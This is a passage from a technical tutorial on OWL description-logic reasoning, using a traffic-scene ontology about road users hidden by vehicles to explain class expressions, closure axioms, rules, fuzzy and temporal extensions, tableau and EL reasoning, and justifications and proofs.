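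$$\text{Scene} \sqcap \exists\text{contains}.(\text{VulnerableRoadUser} \sqcap \exists\text{occludedBy}.\text{MotorVehicle})$$

or, in Manchester syntax, `Scene and (contains some (VulnerableRoadUser and (occludedBy some MotorVehicle)))`. It is easiest to evaluate from the inside out. The table lists the named individuals that the ontology entails to be members at each step.

| Step | Expression | Entailed members |
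|---|---|---|
| 1 | MotorVehicle | o1, o2, o3, o4, o5, o8, r8 |
| 2 | ∃occludedBy.(step 1) | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5, r8 |
| 3 | VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ (step 2) | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5 |
| 4 | ∃contains.(step 3) | s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 |
| 5 | Scene ⊓ (step 4) | s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 |

Step 2 leaves out r6, which has no recorded occluder, and r7, which is behind a hedge. Step 3 drops r8 because it is a car. The resulting expression covers all four missed scenes, but it is slightly too broad as a description of the misses because it also covers s5, in which the detector found the pedestrian behind the van.

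This step-by-step method works because the traffic ontology contains only plain facts and simple general axioms. Suppose the annotator of s2 had seen only the corner of a tall vehicle and recorded o2 as (Van ⊔ Truck). The ontology would then entail neither Van(o2) nor Truck(o2), so anyone who listed the vans, listed the trucks and merged the lists would miss o2. A reasoner has to handle both possibilities together, and since o2 is a motor vehicle either way, s2 still matches.

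### Two clauses, two road users

The brackets in the expression matter. A hurried engineer might write

$$\text{Scene} \sqcap \exists\text{contains}.\text{VulnerableRoadUser} \sqcap \exists\text{contains}.(\exists\text{occludedBy}.\text{MotorVehicle})$$

This flat version also matches s1 to s5 and none of the other three scenes. The two expressions differ on a ninth scene, s9, in which a cyclist, r9, rides in plain view and a car, r10, stands behind a van, o10. The flat expression matches s9 because r9 satisfies the first "some" clause and r10 satisfies the second. The nested expression doesn't match because r9 has no occluder and r10 is not a vulnerable road user.

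Each "some" requires only that a suitable thing exists. The things that satisfy two clauses need not be related unless one clause is inside the other. With only the original eight scenes, an automated search for expressions could return either the flat or the nested version, and a safety manager who received the flat one would start looking at hidden cars.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

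So far the expression has no name. The engineers can attach one with a subclass axiom or an equivalence. Writing $E$ for the nested expression, these are

$$\text{HiddenRoadUserScene} \sqsubseteq E \qquad\qquad \text{HiddenRoadUserScene} \equiv E$$

The subclass axiom makes $E$ a necessary condition for membership in HiddenRoadUserScene. A reasoner with only this axiom puts none of the eight scenes in the class, because satisfying a necessary condition doesn't make something a member. If someone labels s6 a HiddenRoadUserScene by hand, the reasoner infers that s6 contains a vulnerable road user behind a motor vehicle. That road user need not be r6 and may be someone the annotator overlooked.

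The equivalence makes $E$ both necessary and sufficient for membership in the class. The reasoner now infers that s1 to s5 are members, and will do the same for any later scene whose description satisfies $E$. These inferences depend on the sufficient half, $E \sqsubseteq \text{HiddenRoadUserScene}$, which OWL 2 DL also allows on its own.

Equivalences let a reasoner infer subclass relations between classes. If the engineers define HiddenChildScene as a scene that contains a child behind a van, the reasoner infers that every HiddenChildScene is a HiddenRoadUserScene, although nobody entered that axiom. A team can use these inferences to check whether the categories in its safety argument nest as intended.

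*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) formalizes 16 factors from a catalogue of roughly 300 associated with dangerous traffic situations, using all three kinds of condition. "Occluded pedestrian" is defined by an equivalence. "Misconduct" is too broad to define, so it has only sufficient conditions, such as driving without lights at night. For "vulnerable road user with road access", the main text gives only a necessary condition, being near a driveable lane.

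A reasoner could never find a member of that last class from a necessary condition alone, yet the evaluation reports between 0.09 and 0.26 cases per road user per scene at four intersections in Aachen. The explanation is in the appendix, which states the same condition as an equivalence and defines "near" as closer than four metres. A reasoner can then identify members of the class, but the class also includes a pedestrian who stands three metres from the lane behind a railing.

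### "Only", closure and disjointness

The operator "only" does not imply "some". A thing with no occluders belongs to ∀occludedBy.MotorVehicle, since it has none that could violate the condition. Once the engineers have stated that nothing occludes r6, the ontology entails both that r6 is occluded only by motor vehicles and that it is occluded only by hedges.

Hogan and colleagues warn against defining a domestic airport as anything whose flights are all national. Anything known to have no flights, such as a van, would then qualify. They suggest adding the condition that it is an airport. A disused airport would still qualify, so a careful author would also require at least one national flight.

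Open-world reasoning adds a second problem. The child r1 is behind a van, but a reasoner can't infer that r1 belongs to ∀occludedBy.MotorVehicle, because r1 might also be behind a bush that the ontology doesn't record. So r6, a cyclist hidden by nothing, is the only road user that the reasoner can prove is "hidden only by motor vehicles".

What the engineers have left out is a closure axiom, which states that the recorded values are the only ones. For r1 it is

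$$(\forall\text{occludedBy}.\{o1\})(r1)$$

Everything that hides r1 is then o1, o1 is a van, and r1 joins the class.

Classes need closing too. Suppose the carmaker stages test scenes with children and vans, and the engineers write

$$\text{TestScene} \sqsubseteq \exists\text{contains}.\text{Child} \sqcap \exists\text{contains}.\text{Van}$$

They expect it to follow that no test scene contains a truck. It doesn't, because the axiom permits other contents. Adding $\text{TestScene} \sqsubseteq \forall\text{contains}.(\text{Child} \sqcup \text{Van})$ limits the contents to children and vans, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. No axiom prevents a van from also being a truck. The engineers have to add that Van and Truck are disjoint, and then it does. (Children need no extra axiom, since vulnerable road users and motor vehicles are already disjoint.)

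Proving that a scene does not belong to HiddenRoadUserScene takes the same two repairs:

- For s6, the engineers have to state that it contains only r6 and that nothing hides r6.
- For s7, they have to state that it contains only r7, that only o7 hides r7, and that no hedge is a motor vehicle.
- For s8, it is enough to state that it contains only r8, because r8 is a car.

Without these six axioms, a reasoner cannot determine whether the three scenes belong to the class. A program could generate the closure axioms for thousands of scenes, but each axiom is a claim about an image and is false if the annotator overlooked something.

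Definitions that use "not" have the same problem. The ontology of Westhofen and colleagues (2022) defines a pedestrian as a human who drives no vehicle. Having no recorded vehicle isn't enough to meet this definition, so whoever prepares the data has to label pedestrians directly or state that they drive no vehicle.

### Shared lanes and rules

A class expression describes a thing by following properties outward from it. It has no variables, so it can't require two paths to end at the same thing. Suppose the engineers add a property inLane and want the scenes in which a cyclist and a truck share a lane. They can ask for scenes with a cyclist in some lane and a truck in some lane, but these may be different lanes, for the same reason that s9 matched the flat expression. If the lane has a name, they can use that name in both clauses.

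For an unnamed lane, the closest they can get uses an inverse property, written inLane⁻, which relates a lane to whatever is in it:

$$\text{Scene} \sqcap \exists\text{contains}.(\text{Cyclist} \sqcap \exists\text{inLane}.(\exists\text{inLane}^-.\text{Truck}))$$

The cyclist and the truck now share a lane, but the truck might belong to a different scene, recorded at the same spot an hour later. To exclude this, the description would have to return to the scene it started from. Hogan and colleagues note that OWL can't infer relations from such cyclic patterns, for example that a flight is domestic because it connects two airports in the same country.

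Rules do have variables. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) extends OWL with if-then rules such as

$$\text{contains}(s, x) \wedge \text{Cyclist}(x) \wedge \text{inLane}(x, l) \wedge \text{contains}(s, y) \wedge \text{Truck}(y) \wedge \text{inLane}(y, l) \rightarrow \text{SharedLaneScene}(s)$$

Both road users are in the same lane because $l$ appears twice, and in the same scene because $s$ does.

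OWL with unrestricted SWRL rules is undecidable, which means that no program can always finish with the correct answer. *The Semantic Web Rule Language Expressiveness Extensions* (Lawan and Rakib, 2019) describes the usual remedy, DL-safety, which lets variables stand only for individuals named in the ontology. *A Novel Approach to Multimedia Ontology Engineering for Automated Reasoning* (2016) gives the technical form, in which each variable must also occur in a condition outside the description logic, such as O(x), and the ontology developer asserts O of every named individual.

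Conclusions from DL-safe rules are correct, but the restriction to named individuals means that some conclusions are lost. If the ontology entails that the cyclist and the truck share a lane but doesn't name it, the safe version of the rule doesn't apply, even though unnamed lanes were the reason for wanting a rule. For named lanes, a long class expression that covers them one by one would give the same result, so in this example the safe rule is mainly shorter to write.

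Another possible restriction is to exclude recursive rules, in which a rule's conclusion can feed back into its own conditions. *Learning Onto-Relational Rules with Inductive Logic Programming* (2012) reports that, for one description logic, answering queries is undecidable with recursive rules but decidable without them. The shared-lane rule is not recursive, but the result may not apply to it because that logic has far fewer features than OWL 2.

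Lawan and Rakib also note that SWRL can't express vague knowledge, withdraw a fact, or infer one fact from the absence of another. The engineers therefore can't use it to state that a road user with no recorded occluder is visible.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

An individual in an interpretation either belongs to a class or doesn't. This caused a problem when Westhofen and colleagues analysed a scene in which a car had to brake hard because a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles. The deceleration was just under their threshold of 4.61 m/s², so the system did not report strong braking. A lower threshold would cause the same problem for a car whose deceleration was just under the new value.

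Fuzzy description logics replace yes and no with a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, known as Zadeh semantics, "not" subtracts the number from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two numbers. For "some", the rule is

$$(\exists p.C)^{\mathcal{I}}(x) = \sup_{y} \min\left(p^{\mathcal{I}}(x, y),\, C^{\mathcal{I}}(y)\right)$$

where sup is, for a finite domain, simply the largest value. Say a van hides r1 to degree 0.6 and a truck hides r1 to degree 0.5, and both are fully motor vehicles. Then r1 belongs to ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle to degree 0.6. The truck adds nothing, even if the two vehicles together hide the child completely.

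Gebhart, Schröder and Wild (2025), in *Non-expansive Fuzzy ALC*, recall a more general weakness of Zadeh semantics, which is that the degrees make very little difference. In ALC, the basic description logic with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "only", an expression can reach a degree of at least 0.5 exactly when it can have a member in ordinary logic. Below 0.5, the question of whether it can reach a given degree is nearly trivial.

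Łukasiewicz semantics, which adds and subtracts degrees, behaves better logically but makes reasoning with general axioms undecidable. According to *Reasoning in Infinitely Valued G-IALCQ* (Borgwardt and Peñaloza, 2015), most fuzzy description logics with values from 0 to 1 become undecidable once they include negation and general axioms. The family based on Gödel semantics is an exception.

Gebhart and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the minimum and maximum but allows an author to add or subtract a fixed number. An engineer could then write

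$$(\exists\text{contains}.\text{Hidden}) \ominus 0.2 \sqsubseteq \text{Risky}$$

A fuzzy subclass axiom requires anything that belongs to the class on the left to belong to the class on the right to at least the same degree. A scene that contains someone hidden to degree 0.6 is therefore risky to degree at least 0.4. Gebhart and colleagues prove that reasoning with such axioms is EXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time in the worst case, but no worse than for ordinary ALC. Their logic has no counts or listed individuals, so it is much less expressive than OWL 2.

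A degree of truth is different from a degree of belief. An annotator may be certain that a child is half hidden, but only 80% sure that a fully visible figure is a child. OWL can store 0.8 as a data value, but an OWL reasoner will not use it to work out how certain its conclusions are. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit, since they treated their traffic data as perfectly accurate although sensor data are not.

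Probabilistic description logics address this kind of uncertainty. For a given context, *Probabilistic Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCP* (2016) assigns a subclass statement a "belief interval", which runs from the lowest to the highest probability the knowledge base allows. Every value in between is also possible. However, someone has to supply the input probabilities, and the resulting interval may be too wide to act on.

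### Change over time

The traffic ontology doesn't distinguish a van that was in front of the child a second ago from one that is there now. One workaround is to create a new individual for each thing at each moment. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) do this to recognize a cyclist who rides illegitimately over a pedestrian crossing. Their rule has 22 conditions and nine variables. Two of the variables stand for the same cyclist in successive scenes, and a property called identical_to links them.

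A complex urban scene may contain 280 individuals, so 30 seconds at three scenes a second gives 25,200. (The paper gives a total of more than 250,000, apparently a slip by a factor of ten.) Even 25,200 individuals allow more than 600 million pairs for a single property. Westhofen and colleagues therefore reason about each scene separately and then keep only the individuals relevant to time.

Westhofen and colleagues (2024) represent time in the query rather than in the ontology. The data are a sequence of snapshots that share one ontology, and a query can use operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". In their example, the first snapshot records that a human, h, drives a vehicle, and the second is empty. The ontology implies that h is a driver, and an axiom makes drivers and pedestrians disjoint. A query for individuals that are at some point not pedestrians therefore returns h.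 A query for individuals that are never pedestrians returns nothing, because h may have got out of the vehicle by the second snapshot.

Four queries were tested on simulated 20-second scenes with ten snapshots a second, using an ontology of 1,449 axioms. The fastest run took about 25 seconds. A search for vehicles changing lanes without signalling exceeded the ten-hour limit on all but the smallest version of one crossing. These run times may be acceptable for analysing recorded test drives, but not for use in a moving car.

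*Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting* (Westhofen, Jung and Neider, 2025) splits each query into a part about the current snapshot and a part about the remaining ones. This method was faster on every benchmark, in some cases by two orders of magnitude, although the worst case is still exponential.

Temporal operators can also go inside class expressions, for example to define the things that will eventually be pedestrians. *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) explains that such logics can remain decidable if the operators apply only to classes. They become undecidable if they can also state that a relation persists, which the engineers would need to describe a child who stays behind the same van.

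## How a reasoner derives conclusions and traces them to axioms

The traffic ontology has 46 sentences, including the eight Scene assertions and the definition of HiddenRoadUserScene. These sentences entail that s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene if this is true in every model of the ontology. No program can check every model individually because there are infinitely many, so many reasoners look for a counterexample. They try to build a model in which s1 is not a HiddenRoadUserScene, and if every attempt ends in a contradiction, the 46 sentences entail that it is.

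### Four tasks and one search

*A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) lists the basic tasks of an OWL reasoner, among them these four:

- Consistency checking: does the ontology have a model?
- Class satisfiability: does it have a model in which the class $C$ has a member?
- Subsumption: is $C \sqsubseteq D$ true in every model?
- Instance checking: is $C(a)$ true in every model?

A consistent ontology can contain an unsatisfiable class. If the engineers defined VanChild as Van ⊓ Child, no model would contain a VanChild, but the rest of the ontology would work as before.

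The last two tasks reduce to the first. For an ontology $\mathcal{O}$,

$$\mathcal{O} \models C(a) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal{O} \cup \{\neg C(a)\} \text{ has no model}$$
$$\mathcal{O} \models C \sqsubseteq D \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal{O} \cup \{(C \sqcap \neg D)(b)\} \text{ has no model}$$

where ⊨ means "entails" and $b$ is a name that does not occur in $\mathcal{O}$. The second line works because a subclass axiom is false in a model only if some thing belongs to $C$ and not to $D$, and $b$ can stand for that thing. The name has to be new. Suppose a careless programmer tested Van ⊑ Truck with r1 in place of $b$. The assertion (Van ⊓ ¬Truck)(r1) contradicts the ontology, since r1 is a child and no child is a motor vehicle, and the program would report that every van is a truck.

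To test whether a class $C$ is satisfiable, a reasoner only has to add the assertion $C(b)$ and check that a model still exists. One consistency checker can therefore do all four tasks. It can also classify the ontology by finding every subclass relation between its named classes. *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023) notes that consistency, subsumption and classification reduce to one another in polynomial time.

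### A tableau for scene s1

A tableau algorithm starts from the assertions and adds whatever the axioms require until it has either a model or a contradiction. Motik, Shearer and Horrocks (2014), in *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics*, give the usual rules:

| Rule | Given | Add |
|---|---|---|
| ⊓ | $(C \sqcap D)(a)$ | $C(a)$ and $D(a)$ |
| ⊔ | $(C \sqcup D)(a)$ | $C(a)$ or $D(a)$; if one fails, try the other |
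| ∃ | $(\exists p.C)(a)$ | $p(a, b)$ and $C(b)$ for a new individual $b$ |
| ∀ | $(\forall p.C)(a)$ and $p(a, b)$ | $C(b)$ |
| ⊑ | $C \sqsubseteq D$ and any individual $a$ | $(\neg C \sqcup D)(a)$ |

The ⊔-rule splits the search into branches. A branch closes when it contains both an assertion and its negation. The search for s1 goes as follows, where $E$ stands for the nested expression in the definition.

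1. Assume ¬HiddenRoadUserScene(s1).
2. The sufficient half of the definition, $E \sqsubseteq \text{HiddenRoadUserScene}$, gives $(\neg E \sqcup \text{HiddenRoadUserScene})(s1)$. The second option contradicts step 1, which leaves $\neg E(s1)$.
3. Moving the "not" inwards turns $\neg E$ into
$$\neg\text{Scene} \sqcup \forall\text{contains}.(\neg\text{VulnerableRoadUser} \sqcup \forall\text{occludedBy}.\neg\text{MotorVehicle})$$
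The first option fails because s1 is a scene.
4. Since s1 contains r1, the ∀-rule gives $(\neg\text{VulnerableRoadUser} \sqcup \forall\text{occludedBy}.\neg\text{MotorVehicle})(r1)$.
5. Try ¬VulnerableRoadUser(r1). But r1 is a child, every child is a pedestrian and every pedestrian is a vulnerable road user, so this fails.
6. Try $(\forall\text{occludedBy}.\neg\text{MotorVehicle})(r1)$. Since o1 hides r1, the ∀-rule gives ¬MotorVehicle(o1). But o1 is a van and every van is a motor vehicle, so this fails too.

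No options remain, so no model makes the assumption true, and s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene.

For s6, the same search derives $(\forall\text{occludedBy}.\neg\text{MotorVehicle})(r6)$, but there is no occludedBy assertion to apply it to. After the algorithm has processed the other individuals, this branch is still open and describes a model in which s6 is not in the class. The reasoner therefore reports that the statement does not follow.

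The rules are simple, but applying them literally takes a lot of computation. An equivalence counts as two subclass axioms and the disjointness axiom as one, so the traffic ontology has nine. With 23 named individuals, the ⊑-rule adds 207 two-way choices. In most of these, one option fails immediately, but trying them in a bad order can make the algorithm repeat work exponentially often. Motik and colleagues show this with a single general axiom and a chain of individuals. If the program instead treats the axiom as a one-way rule, it finds the contradiction without guessing. Their reasoner, HermiT, does this and makes no guesses on ontologies that need none, including the medical terminology SNOMED CT.

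The ∃-rule can make the search run forever. If every van were behind some van, the rule would keep adding a new van in front of the last one. Tableau algorithms prevent this by blocking, which means they stop expanding a new individual when it has the same relevant classes and relations as an earlier one.

### Completion rules for EL

EL is a small description logic with "and", "some" and the class of everything, but without "or", "not" or "only". Since nothing in it requires a choice, a reasoner can work forwards from the axioms without looking for a counterexample. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, compare three sets of rules for this. In the textbook set, the three that do most of the work are

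$$\frac{A \sqsubseteq B \quad B \sqsubseteq C}{A \sqsubseteq C} \qquad \frac{A \sqsubseteq B_1 \quad A \sqsubseteq B_2 \quad B_1 \sqcap B_2 \sqsubseteq C}{A \sqsubseteq C} \qquad \frac{A \sqsubseteq \exists p.B_1 \quad B_1 \sqsubseteq B_2 \quad \exists p.B_2 \sqsubseteq C}{A \sqsubseteq C}$$

where the sentence below each line follows from those above it. Call them the chain, "and" and "some" rules.

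With them, a reasoner can derive the earlier result that every HiddenChildScene is a HiddenRoadUserScene. The program first breaks the two definitions into short axioms by inventing names for their parts. HiddenChild stands for the child behind a van, BehindVehicle for anything behind a motor vehicle, HiddenUser for a vulnerable road user who is BehindVehicle, and HasHiddenUser for anything that contains a HiddenUser. Then:

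1. HiddenChild ⊑ Child, so the chain rule, applied twice, gives HiddenChild ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser.
2. HiddenChild ⊑ ∃occludedBy.Van and Van ⊑ MotorVehicle, so the "some" rule gives HiddenChild ⊑ BehindVehicle.
3. The "and" rule combines these into HiddenChild ⊑ HiddenUser.
4. HiddenChildScene ⊑ ∃contains.HiddenChild, so the "some" rule gives HiddenChildScene ⊑ HasHiddenUser.
5. HiddenChildScene ⊑ Scene, so the "and" rule gives HiddenChildScene ⊑ HiddenRoadUserScene.

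The rules produce only short statements built from a fixed set of names. With $n$ class names there are at most $n^2$ statements of the form $A \sqsubseteq B$, so the process stops after polynomially many steps. A single run finds all the subclass relations, whereas a tableau reasoner may need a separate search for each pair of classes.

### The three profiles

The World Wide Web Consortium defines three versions of OWL 2, called profiles, that allow fewer operators so that reasoning is faster. The table compares them with full OWL 2 DL. "Left" and "right" mean the two sides of a subclass axiom, and the worst case is for consistency checking.

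| Version | Permitted operators | Worst case | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | all those in the previous section, with limits on chains and counts | N2EXPTIME-complete | detailed definitions, moderate data |
| EL | "and", "some", "value", property chains; no "or", "only", counts or inverses | P-complete | very large terminologies |
| QL | left: a class name or "some" of anything; right: "and", "some", "not"; inverses but no chains | NLogSpace-complete | querying large databases |
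| RL | left: "and", "or", "some"; right: "and", "not", "only", maximum of 0 or 1 | P-complete | rule engines over large data |

A P-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, and an NLogSpace-complete one is at least as easy. A QL reasoner can rewrite a query so that an ordinary database can answer it. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* that adding inverse properties alone to EL makes reasoning EXPTIME-complete, as hard as in ALC.

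All 46 sentences of the traffic ontology fit into EL. The uncertain record (Van ⊔ Truck)(o2) and the closure axioms, which use "only", would not. The engineers can still state that nothing hides r6 by adding a class Unoccluded, making it disjoint from ∃occludedBy.⊤, and asserting Unoccluded(r6).

RL allows the sufficient half of the definition, so an RL reasoner can infer that s1 to s5 meet it. RL does not allow the necessary half, because "some" on the right side of a subclass axiom can require unnamed individuals to exist. The sufficient half cannot be expressed in QL, but the engineers could run $E$ as a query and get the same five scenes.

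Some extensions of EL still allow reasoning in polynomial time. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (Casini, Straccia and Meyer, 2018) presents a method for handling defeasible statements, which typically hold but allow exceptions. The method uses a series of ordinary EL subsumption tests, so it needs no new reasoner, and it runs in polynomial time.

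Worst cases are a poor guide to actual running times. Recent measurements often time a larger task that calls a reasoner repeatedly. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) computed explanations for ontologies of up to 10,000 axioms, using HermiT and ELK, a reasoner for EL. An explanation took an average of 2.84 seconds for the EL ontologies and 8.81 seconds for those in ALCI (ALC with inverse properties). The slowest took 387 and 494 seconds, respectively. On average, the program solved about 35 of the 50 problems per ontology within ten minutes, so these average times leave out the hardest cases. The two groups also contained different ontologies, so the difference in logic may not account for the whole gap.

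### The justification for s1

A reasoner's yes is of little use to a safety manager who doubts it. The manager needs to know which of the 46 sentences it depends on. A justification for a statement $\alpha$ is a set $\mathcal{J} \subseteq \mathcal{O}$ such that

$$\mathcal{J} \models \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{J}' \not\models \alpha \ \text{ for every } \mathcal{J}' \subsetneq \mathcal{J}$$

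In words, the axioms in $\mathcal{J}$ suffice for $\alpha$, and none of them is superfluous. The justification for HiddenRoadUserScene(s1) has nine axioms:

$$\text{Scene}(s1) \quad \text{contains}(s1, r1) \quad \text{Child}(r1) \quad \text{occludedBy}(r1, o1) \quad \text{Van}(o1)$$
$$\text{Child} \sqsubseteq \text{Pedestrian} \quad \text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \text{VulnerableRoadUser} \quad \text{Van} \sqsubseteq \text{MotorVehicle}$$
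$$\text{HiddenRoadUserScene} \equiv E$$

These are the axioms that closed the branches of the tableau. Removing any one of them would have left a branch open. For example, without Van ⊑ MotorVehicle, nothing contradicts ¬MotorVehicle(o1) in step 6.

A manager who disputes the conclusion has nine sentences to check. Five are claims about one image, three are general facts, and one is a definition the engineers chose.

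None of the nine axioms is about the detector. The justification explains why the ontology implies that s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene, not why the network missed the child. In scene s5, the detector found the pedestrian behind the van, r5, yet the justification is the same as that for s1 except that it needs one axiom fewer, because the data already record r5 as a pedestrian. If the carmaker replaced the detector with one that never misses anybody, neither justification would change. Even where a network supplies some of the assertions, the justification starts from those assertions and not from the computation that produced them.

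### Finding one justification and finding all of them

The simplest method, described in *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020), starts with the whole ontology and tries deleting axioms one at a time. For each axiom, a reasoner tests whether the statement still follows from the remaining axioms. If it does, the method discards the axiom permanently; otherwise it keeps it. For s1 this takes 46 tests. The method discards Van(o2), because a van in another scene is irrelevant, and keeps Van(o1).

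A single pass is enough because description logic is monotonic, meaning that removing axioms never creates new entailments. If the statement no longer follows without Van(o1), removing more axioms cannot make it follow again.

A statement can have several justifications, and the order of deletion determines which one the program finds. Suppose a second annotator adds Pedestrian(r1) to the data. The statement now has two justifications, the original nine axioms and a set of eight in which Pedestrian(r1) replaces both Child(r1) and Child ⊑ Pedestrian. If the program tests Pedestrian(r1) first, it deletes that axiom and ends with the nine, but if it tests Child(r1) first, it ends with the eight.

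A program can find both with the hitting-set tree, which Raymond Reiter devised for diagnosing faults. *A Framework for Reasoning on Probabilistic Description Logics* (2020) describes its use for justifications, in which the program finds one, removes one of its axioms from the ontology, and searches again. For s1, the tree grows like this.

1. The root holds the nine-axiom justification and has nine branches, one for the removal of each axiom.
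2. Both justifications share seven of the nine. Removing any of these destroys the entailment, so seven branches end.
3. Removing Child(r1) leaves the entailment intact, and a new search finds the eight-axiom justification. The branch that removes Child ⊑ Pedestrian leads to the same justification, which the program can reuse without another search.
4. Below these two branches, the program removes each of the eight axioms in turn. The entailment fails every time, so there is no third justification.

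The axioms removed along a finished branch include at least one from every justification, hence the name "hitting set". This property also makes the tree useful for repairing wrong axioms.

The number of justifications can grow exponentially. Peñaloza illustrates this with a graph in which a traveller passes through $n$ stages and has two routes at each. Every complete path is a separate justification for "the end is reachable from the start", so there are $2^n$ justifications, or 1,024 for ten stages. In EL, a program can find one justification in polynomial time, but finding one with at most $k$ axioms is NP-complete. Some applications need only some of the justifications. *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) branches only on facts that can change during a plan, and ignores justifications that differ only in the fixed axioms.

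The deletion method is a black-box method because it uses a reasoner without altering it. A glass-box method modifies the reasoner to record which axioms it uses. The modified reasoner has to explore every derivation, whereas an ordinary one can stop at the first, and Peñaloza reports that the modified tableau algorithms perform badly in practice. A more successful approach for EL translates the completion steps into propositional logic and uses existing tools for that logic to do the search. Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, has a black-box explanation service.

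### From justifications to proofs

A justification lists the premises but leaves the reasoning to the reader. A proof adds the steps in between:

| Step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child(r1), Child ⊑ Pedestrian | Pedestrian(r1) |
| 2 | step 1, Pedestrian ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser | VulnerableRoadUser(r1) |
| 3 | Van(o1), Van ⊑ MotorVehicle | MotorVehicle(o1) |
| 4 | step 3, occludedBy(r1, o1) | (∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle)(r1) |
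| 5 | steps 2 and 4 | (VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle)(r1) |
| 6 | step 5, contains(s1, r1) | (∃contains.(VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃occludedBy.MotorVehicle))(s1) |
| 7 | step 6, Scene(s1), the definition | HiddenRoadUserScene(s1) |

Drawn as a tree, the proof has nine axioms as its leaves and seven derived statements above them, so its size is 16. Its depth, the longest path from a leaf to the conclusion, is 5. Alrabbaa and colleagues also use cutwidth, which reflects how many earlier statements a reader must remember when reading the proof line by line. This proof has a cutwidth of 3 when its statements are in the best order.

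Finding the smallest proof can be much harder than finding a proof. *Finding Small Proofs* shows that deciding whether a proof with at most $n$ statements exists is NP-complete, even if the reasoner offers only polynomially many possible steps. The problem is hard because a statement that takes many steps to derive may still make the whole proof smaller if several later steps reuse it. If the proof has to be a tree, in which each use of a statement needs its own derivation, a method similar to a shortest-path search solves the problem in polynomial time.

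For logics beyond EL, Alrabbaa and colleagues build proofs by forgetting, eliminating one name at a time while keeping every consequence that doesn't mention it. For example, forgetting Pedestrian turns Child ⊑ Pedestrian and Pedestrian ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser into Child ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser. These proofs are shorter, but a single step can hide a lot of reasoning. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) compared them with detailed proofs on 327 entailments from biomedical ontologies. The detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, but their steps scored 10% lower on a measure of complexity.

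Another way to shorten a proof is to leave out what the reader already knows. A traffic engineer, for example, doesn't need steps 1 to 3. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof viewer in which users can mark terms as known, and the program hides the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. In a test on 2,000 entailments from SNOMED CT, with published specialist vocabularies as the known terms, 770 proofs shrank, 91 of them to the conclusion alone. The other 1,230 stayed the same size, including some that consisted largely of known terms.

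### Why s1 and not s6?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. A manager may want to know why s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene when s6, which also contains a vulnerable road user, is not. A justification for s1 and a separate list of what s6 lacks may cite different conditions. Koopmann and colleagues illustrate this with a job applicant, Alice, who counts as qualified because she leads a research group. A separate explanation for Bob, who was unsuccessful, might be that he would have qualified with funding. Alice has funding too, but her explanation doesn't mention it, so the two explanations don't show how she differs from Bob.

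Their contrastive explanations use one pattern for both individuals. The pattern contains variables, and it has two parts: a commonality, which holds for both, and a difference, which holds only for the first. Filling in the variables for the first individual has to give a minimal set of facts that, together with the general axioms, entail its membership. Filling them in for the second shows what would have to be added. For s1 and s6, one explanation is

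$$\text{common: } \text{Scene}(x),\ \text{contains}(x, y),\ \text{VulnerableRoadUser}(y),\ \text{MotorVehicle}(z)$$
$$\text{different: } \text{occludedBy}(y, z)$$

with $(x, y, z)$ standing for (s1, r1, o1) in one case and (s6, r6, o1) in the other. Both scenes contain a vulnerable road user, and what s6 lacks is a motor vehicle hiding that person.

The van o1 appears in both cases although it belongs to scene s1. Reusing it keeps the difference to one fact, and no axiom rules this out. A new, unnamed vehicle would be more natural, but the difference would then also have to include MotorVehicle($z$), so the smallest explanation is not always the one an engineer would give.

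Koopmann and colleagues call an explanation semantic when its pattern can use entailed facts, such as VulnerableRoadUser(r6) here. A syntactic explanation may use only recorded assertions, so it would have to include Child($y$) in the difference, wrongly suggesting that s6 needs a child. But semantic explanations also allow useless answers, such as that s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene and s6 isn't. Preferring explanations with the largest commonality rules that answer out.

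"Not" in the question means only that the ontology does not entail the statement. If the engineers have asserted Unoccluded(r6), the added fact occludedBy(r6, o1) would contradict it, and the explanation lists Unoccluded(r6) as a conflict. Avoiding such conflicts can require exponentially many new individuals. A program with access to a reasoner can find, in polynomial time, a difference from which nothing can be left out. In the tests described above, the differences averaged fewer than two facts, and conflicts never occurred in the EL ontologies.

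*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts two classes for one individual, as in "Why is r8 a motor vehicle and not a vulnerable road user?" Its explanations can cite general axioms, whereas those of Koopmann and colleagues cite only facts about individuals. Neither kind can explain why the detector treated s1 and s5 differently. Both scenes belong to HiddenRoadUserScene, so there is no contrast between them for this class.

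### How well people follow justifications and proofs

Matthew Horridge and colleagues proposed a score for how hard a justification is to understand and evaluated it in user studies. The score rises with the depth of the class expressions, the number of different operators and kinds of axiom, and features that often mislead people, such as a class that turns out to be necessarily empty. Researchers now also apply it to individual proof steps, as in the comparison of detailed and forgetting-based proofs.

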